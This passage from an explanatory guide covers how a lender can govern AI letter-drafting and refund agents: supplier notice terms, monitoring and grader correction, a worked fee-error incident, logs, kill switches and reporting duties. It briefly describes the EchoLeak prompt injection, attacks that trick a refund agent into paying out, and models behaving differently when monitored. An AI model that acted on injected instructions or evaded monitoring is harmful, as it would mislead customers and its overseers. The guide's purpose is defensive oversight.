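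"Material" needs care here as well. To a supplier, putting formatting marks around code in 2023 may have seemed trivial, but it could stop a customer's software from working. The lender would do better to ask for notice of every new version and decide for itself which ones matter. For use B, the most useful terms would be:

- at least 60 days' notice before the supplier replaces or retires a model, and notice of changes to filters and default instructions;
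- access to the old and new versions at the same time throughout that period;
- permission to run automated tests on both;
- the option to return to the old version until the period ends;
- an exception for urgent security fixes, with an explanation within two days;
- the same duties for any reseller or subcontractor.

A small lender may not get all of this from a large AI company that sells on standard terms. It can choose a supplier with a longer published notice period, or buy through an intermediary that will negotiate. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but this is likely to suit a large bank better than a small lender. A lender could also use an open model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, and keep its own copy. That protects the lender from a forced retirement of the model, but the lender then has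 to run and secure the model itself.

If the supplier won't offer a dated version of its model, the model can change overnight without notice. The lender can still use it for low-risk work, such as notes of meetings about parking, but it would be reckless to connect the refund agent to it.

### The risk of staying on an old version

An owner who keeps a well-tested, working version for as long as possible also keeps its weaknesses. Attackers can share the messages that fool it, and the supplier has less reason to improve a model it plans to switch off. Anthropic warns in its retirement guidance that models marked for retirement are likely to be less reliable than active ones.

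Some unannounced changes are also good for customers. Iyer lists EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025 in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could extract data by sending a message with hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. If a contract had made Microsoft wait 60 days while every customer tested the fix, all of them would have remained exposed during that time.

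The lender therefore needs a fast route for security fixes. It could accept the fix at once, run the 50-message test the same day, and restrict what the tool may do until the full test is complete. For the refund agent, that might mean returning to the $10 limit for a week. The owner shouldn't be able to use this route for new features, even if she thinks they're urgent.

To assess the risk of keeping an old version, the lender can include attacks in the paired comparison. Suppose the two models write equally good letters, but 12 of 200 attacks succeed against the old one and three against the new. That would be a good reason to switch, although the result wouldn't predict how often real attacks succeed, and the new model may have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The lender should switch the refund agent first, because a stranger's message can make it pay out money, while an employee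 reads each fee letter before it goes out.

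## Monitoring, incidents and the power to stop

Tests show how a version performs on messages the lender already has. Once the version is writing to customers, the lender also needs to monitor the letters and how people use them, and be able to stop the tool when the results look bad.

### Letters without outcomes

The lender monitors its loan score by repeating the outcomes analysis from its validation. Each quarter it compares the score's predictions for loans made a year earlier with the borrowers' repayment records. The results arrive late, but determining whether a borrower repaid doesn't require judgement.

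This method fails for letters about fees, because a customer may simply pay a wrong fee, and the payment will look ordinary in the lender's accounts. Technical monitoring doesn't help either. The National Law Review reports that the OCC recognises that an AI system can run normally in a technical sense while causing harm.

Practitioners elsewhere have the same difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 people from industry, universities and government. Participants complained that they lacked reliable reference answers for checking a system in use. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the lender.

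| Category | What the lender could measure | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of letters with a serious error | Few reliable reference answers |
| Operational | Failed requests and slow replies | Logs scattered across several systems |
| Human factors | How reviewers and customers use the letters | Little research on how people and systems influence each other |
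| Security | Attempts to trick the refund agent | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Letters that could break consumer law | Complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers get worse answers | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any one case |

Human factors has the longest list of gaps, and it took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published excerpts. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the topic. That seems plausible, but the counts reflect what participants chose to discuss, not where monitoring fails most often. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so they provide little evidence about the agents that companies have adopted since.

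The report documents problems but does not offer solutions. For example, participants wanted thresholds that would trigger action, but there was no agreed way to set them. In its March announcement of the report, NIST (2026) listed how to balance automated and human checking among the open questions.

### Substitutes for an outcome

The most dependable substitute is a random sample of letters that experts grade. If the lender grades 300 drafts a month and 12 are bad, it estimates a rate of 4%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. One month's sample therefore can't show whether the rate has risen from 3% to 5%. The lender needs to sample both drafts, which measures the model, and finished letters, which measures the model and the reviewers together. If it samples only finished letters, careful reviewers can hide a worsening model for months.

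Reviewers' corrections are very easy to collect. What reviewers change can be very informative, although the number of corrections is as ambiguous as an override rate. If three employees change the same figure in one week, something is probably wrong with that figure. Software can separate changes to amounts, dates and promises from changes of style.

Complaints reveal harm that nobody inside the company thought to look for, but customers can't complain about harm they don't notice. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Fewer complaints could mean that the letters have improved or that the complaints form has become harder to find.

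The lender can also track what customers ask about. Software can group messages by topic each week and report, for example, that questions about a new savings account have grown from 1% of the total to 8%. That is a good reason to grade more of the letters about the account, because the lender has little test evidence for them, though the increase doesn't show that any of them are wrong.

### Correcting an automated grader

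People can't grade every draft, so many organisations use a second language model to do it. This model receives the customer's message, the draft, the fee schedule and a marking guide, and flags drafts that look bad. It misses some bad drafts and flags some good ones, so the share it flags isn't an accurate measure of the share that are bad.

Suppose it flags 6% of drafts. On letters that people had already graded, it caught 80% of the bad ones and passed 97% of the good ones. If *p* is the true share of bad drafts, the flags consist of 80% of the bad drafts plus 3% of the good ones:

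0.80*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) = 0.06

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The grader flags 240 of the lender's 4,000 drafts each month. About 125 of those are bad and 115 are good, while another 31 bad drafts go unflagged.

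The estimate depends heavily on the 97% pass rate. The true share of bad drafts is 1.3% if the grader passes 95% of good ones, and 6.3% if it passes 99%. Measuring the pass rate on 300 good letters leaves a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the lender couldn't rule out either figure. With 3,000 good letters, the estimate would narrow to between roughly 3.1% and 4.6%.

The 80% is also hard to measure. At an error rate of 3.9%, people would have to grade more than 5,000 drafts to find 200 bad ones. Planting errors in good letters is quicker, but a grader may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones.

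A more serious problem arises when the grader misses the same errors as the model, which can happen if both come from the same supplier or rely on the same faulty document. Suppose a new fault spoils another 3% of drafts, and the grader flags these at the same rate as good ones. It still flags 6% of all drafts, so the formula still gives an estimate of 3.9% bad drafts, but the true rate is now 6.9%. The grader now catches only 47% of bad drafts, while the lender still uses the old figure of 80% in the formula.

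As with the flags that choose letters for review, people can detect this by reading a random sample of the drafts that passed. A sample of 300 would contain two or three bad drafts before the new fault and about 12 after it. Reading that many each month, at four minutes per draft, takes 20 hours. The check works only if the people reading don't miss the same errors as the grader, so they should compare fees with the lender's billing records rather than the schedule that the model and the grader both read.

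A grader from another supplier may help, though it could have learned similar tendencies from similar training data. The automated grader is most useful for detecting sudden changes and selecting drafts for people to read. It shouldn't be the only evidence that the letters are good enough.

### Monitoring the reviewers

The quality of use B depends on its reviewers as well as its model, so the lender has to monitor both. It can record how often each reviewer approves a draft unchanged, how long they spend on each draft, and how many planted errors they catch.

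Approval rates and times are easy to collect but also easy to misread. An employee may approve a draft in 15 seconds because it is two sentences long, or take ten minutes because the phone rang. Trends across the whole team are more informative. If the median time falls from 110 seconds to 40 while the number of letters doubles, the most likely explanation is the workload. Staff also adapt to measures that affect their pay. They can change words that were fine if the lender rewards corrections, or leave a draft open without working on it if the lender judges them on time.

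Planted errors come closer to measuring what the lender wants to know, but they can't rank individuals. Suppose ten employees all have a true catch rate of 70%, and each sees ten planted errors in a month. Each has a 15% chance of catching five or fewer, so in a typical month one or two will look poor through bad luck. The team's combined result, out of 100, is much steadier. An extreme individual result is still informative, since an employee with a 70% catch rate would miss all ten only about once in 170,000 months.

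These records raise a privacy objection because they describe people's work minute by minute. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and activity details can identify a user even when the record contains no name. Removing names would protect nobody in a team of ten. The lender can instead delete individual times after a month and keep only team averages.

The labour objection concerns how managers use the results. An employer could start timing reviews to check whether the review process works, then use the times to demand faster work or choose whom to dismiss. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to hide the problems the lender needs them to report. Managers could also use the results to blame reviewers for a workload the managers set.

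The lender also owes customers a check that somebody actually performs, and it can't show that without some measurement of reviewers. A reasonable compromise is to agree the purposes of measurement with staff or their union beforehand, report results by team, and normally show individual results only to the employee and a trainer. Managers would see an individual's record only in extreme cases, such as 200 approvals in ten minutes.

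In the EU, the choice of software also affects the lender's legal duties. The AI Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as a high-risk use. A simple timer wouldn't qualify, but a model that scored reviewers' diligence probably would, and the lender could then have more legal duties for that model than for the letters being reviewed.

### One false fee, from detection to repair

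Suppose the lender plans to raise its late-payment fee from $25 to $35 in September. On a Monday in June, the product team adds the new amount and its start date to the fee schedule, beside the old one. Nobody on that team knows that the letter tool reads the schedule, so nobody records the edit or runs the test messages. About 30 of the 200 letters the lender sends each working day concern this fee, and the model now puts $35 in about 15 of them. Reviewers correct three a day, and the other 12 go out with the wrong fee.

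**Detection.** The software that compares amounts with the schedule accepts these letters because the schedule lists $35. The automated grader reads the same page, so it passes them too. The following Monday, a complaints handler begins grading 75 random letters from the first week. She knows from her work that the fee is still $25, and by Wednesday she has found four letters with the wrong amount. If somebody had been reading the reviewers' corrections, the lender could have known a week earlier, when nine reviewers had changed the same figure.

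**Suspension.** That afternoon the lender stops sending letters from the tool and holds those that staff have approved but not yet sent. By then 96 wrong letters have gone out, 12 a day for eight working days.

**Finding every affected customer.** Nobody recorded the change, so the wrong letters have the same set-up number as the earlier, correct ones. But the lender also stores the exact text that software inserted into each prompt, so staff can identify the 1,600 letters written with the edited schedule. Staff spend eight hours reading the 240 that mention the late-payment fee and find the 96 wrong ones. A search for "$35" would have missed seven of these, in which the model wrote the amount in words or included it in a total. Call notes show that employees read a draft aloud to four more customers, so the mistake affected 100 people.

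**Correction.** Sixty customers haven't paid yet and need only a corrected letter. The other 40 overpaid by $10 each, and three of them were also charged a $30 overdraft fee because of the payment. The lender repays $490 in all. Staff apologise with a standard letter because the tool is still suspended. Somebody outside the lending team then rereads 50 of the 144 letters that staff had judged correct, and confirms that all 40 repayments arrived. According to Legal 500, the OCC suggests this kind of independent verification.

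The live fee schedule is a more likely cause than a supplier's update, because the lender's nightly test uses a saved copy of the schedule and its results haven't changed. It is more useful to record that the product team could edit the schedule without anyone testing the letters, and that every automatic check relied on that schedule, than to record that "the model confabulated" and ask the supplier for a better model. The lender changes the software so that it inserts only fees in force that day, and requires approval before an edited schedule reaches the tool.

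The report to senior management gives the cause, the number of customers affected, the repayments and the time to detection. Detection time matters most for the next incident, because the number of wrong letters is the number sent per day multiplied by the days before someone stops them. Reading corrections every day would have cut the total from 96 to about 36.

Morrison Foerster report that the OCC wants monitoring to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Here the fault affected 6% of letters, enough to noticeably affect the average. A fault that misled one customer a week about a repossession might never appear in the weekly sample. For harms that serious, the lender should send every relevant message to staff instead of relying on monitoring to find the mistake.

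### What the logs must contain

The search for affected customers would have failed if the lender had stored only the finished letters. For each letter it needs:

- the customer's message and the exact text inserted into the prompt;
- the set-up number, the draft and the grader's result;
- the reviewer's changes and the times at which she opened and approved the draft;
- the final letter, its recipient and the time of sending.

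These facts are usually stored in different places, such as the customer database, the supplier's service and the email system. Participants in the NIST workshops described the same difficulty with logs. The lender can solve most of this problem by giving each letter one reference number and storing that number in every system. It also needs its own copies, because its supplier keeps prompts for only 30 days and some customers will complain after that.

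For an agent, the log should include every action it attempts, the permission it uses and any human approval. The agent also needs its own login. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of respondents said they couldn't clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. If the refund agent used an employee's account, the lender might spend the first day of an investigation working out whether the employee had made the payments.

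Complete logs also create a privacy risk. The lender's logs would contain messages about deaths, illnesses and lost jobs, so anyone who stole them would learn more than they could from the finished letters. The lender should restrict access, record who opens the logs and set a deletion date. Deleting the logs too early would destroy the evidence needed to repay customers, so a reasonable minimum is to keep them for as long as customers can still claim. National Law Review advises banks to preserve prompts and activity logs after an incident, so the lender should pause automatic deletion as soon as an incident begins.

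### Who may stop the tool

The lender could let any reviewer pause the letters, but require the head of lending and the validator to agree before sending resumes. A mistaken pause adds a few hours of work, which is less harmful than letting misleading letters keep reaching customers. Staff will use this power only if they aren't penalised for false alarms, and someone must have it at night and at weekends if the tool runs then.

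Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that a kill switch, the control that takes an AI system out of use, needs a named owner, clear conditions for using it and a plan for continuing the work without the system. Without such a plan, managers may leave a failing system running because essential business depends on it.

The lender is right to suspend AI drafting for all letters on Wednesday afternoon, when nobody knows whether the fault affects one fee or all of them. Once somebody has checked, it should restart drafting for the unaffected letters, because a full suspension can cost more than the fault. Writing a letter takes eight minutes and checking a draft takes two, so suspending drafting for all 200 letters a day adds 20 hours of work, or $600 at $30 an hour. Suspending it for only the 30 about late payment adds three hours, or $90. If each of the 12 wrong letters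 did $30 of harm, the average in the impact assessment, the fault would cost $360 a day, which is more than the partial suspension but less than the full one.

The fallback for use B relies mostly on staff. Writing 200 letters a day takes about 27 staff hours, more than three employees' work, and the lender may have reassigned those employees once the tool made them unnecessary. It can use standard letters for simple questions, return to an earlier approved set-up, and send the remaining customers a short note saying their reply will take longer. Staff would answer urgent messages first, especially those that mention hardship. The lender should test the fallback for a morning every few months, to check whether it works and to keep staff practised at writing the letters.

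### Limits and shutdown for agents

The refund agent can do more damage before anyone notices, so it needs controls that act without a person. According to Greenberg Traurig, the controls that the OCC mentions include rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallbacks. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. A circuit breaker is software that suspends the agent automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, whereas a person normally operates a kill switch.

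If the agent normally pays about two refunds an hour, the lender could set the circuit breaker to trip at 15 an hour. With each refund limited to $10, a sudden fault would cost at most $150 before the agent stopped. An attacker could stay below this threshold by claiming three extra refunds an hour, which would cost $720 a day, so the lender still needs its monthly cap. A customer's own AI assistant could also submit hundreds of claims overnight. Morrison Foerster note that a bank's plans may cover outside agents that interact with it through its ordinary channels.

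To shut an agent down, the lender has to block its login, so that it can no longer pay anyone, and cancel the refunds held until the next morning. Staff then look for half-finished work, such as a customer whose record shows a refund that the bank never sent. Closing the agent's window isn't enough, and telling it to stop is no more reliable than a limit written in its prompt. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the circuit breaker or delete its own logs.

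These controls also help with a difficulty that Rao and colleagues list under security, which is that a model may behave better when it is being watched. A spending cap works the same way however the model behaves when watched. But neither a cap nor a circuit breaker that counts only payments would catch wrongful refusals, so the lender should also set an alarm for an unusual number of refusals.

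### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

By the middle of 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. In October the questions about agents became more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, lists what the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wanted to know:

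- what limits a bank places on its AI systems, and what prevents agents from exceeding their authority;
- how the bank monitors and approves their actions, and whether people remain involved in important decisions;
- whether it can track and audit what agents decide;
- how it can shut autonomous systems down.

The regulators also asked both small and large banks whether they used Chinese-developed models and whether they used agents to respond to cyberattacks. The sources said the regulators were still gathering information and hadn't yet told banks what to do. All three agencies declined to comment. The OCC published its framework for examiners about three weeks later.

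European supervisors focused more on recovery from attacks. Khaleej Times reports that the European Central Bank had given banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better back-ups. Euro-zone banks were also to map their uses of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology. Such systems are expensive and would be excessive for a tool that drafts fee letters.

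Some evidence suggests that American banks weren't ready for the questions about shutdown. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products. Asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% chose kill-switch procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of these figures, and it overstates the result because the survey counted employees, not banks, and a bank can have a working kill switch even if that is where it is least prepared. The survey does show that many bankers consider these two areas weak.

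### Reporting duties

No general rule requires an American bank to report every AI mistake to a regulator. Its existing duties depend on what happened, whether or not AI was involved. National Law Review notes that a bank is still responsible for a false statement to a customer even when a model wrote it. If the lender operated in both the United States and the EU, the most relevant reporting rules would apply to the June incident as follows.

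| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | The false fee letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank incident rule | A computer-security incident that materially disrupts the bank or is likely to | 36 hours after the bank decides that it qualifies | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Immediately, to the supplier and then the authorities | No, because the use isn't high-risk |
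| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after discovery, where feasible | Only if letters went to the wrong people |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major technology incident at a financial firm | An initial notice within four hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of discovery | Very unlikely at this size |

The AI Act's duty would matter more for the loan score once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. If the score unlawfully discriminated against a group of applicants, that could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The lender would have to tell the supplier first, then the authorities. The Act also requires deployers of a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

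Contracts can add further duties, as Morrison Foerster notes, for instance to an insurer or a company for which the lender sends letters. The lender may also choose to tell its regulator about an incident that no rule covers, particularly if customers lost money. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies had little incentive to report incidents, and one was unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour rather than a security flaw. The lender should establish beforehand whom to contact and by when for each kind of incident, since 36 hours leaves little time to work out which rule applies.
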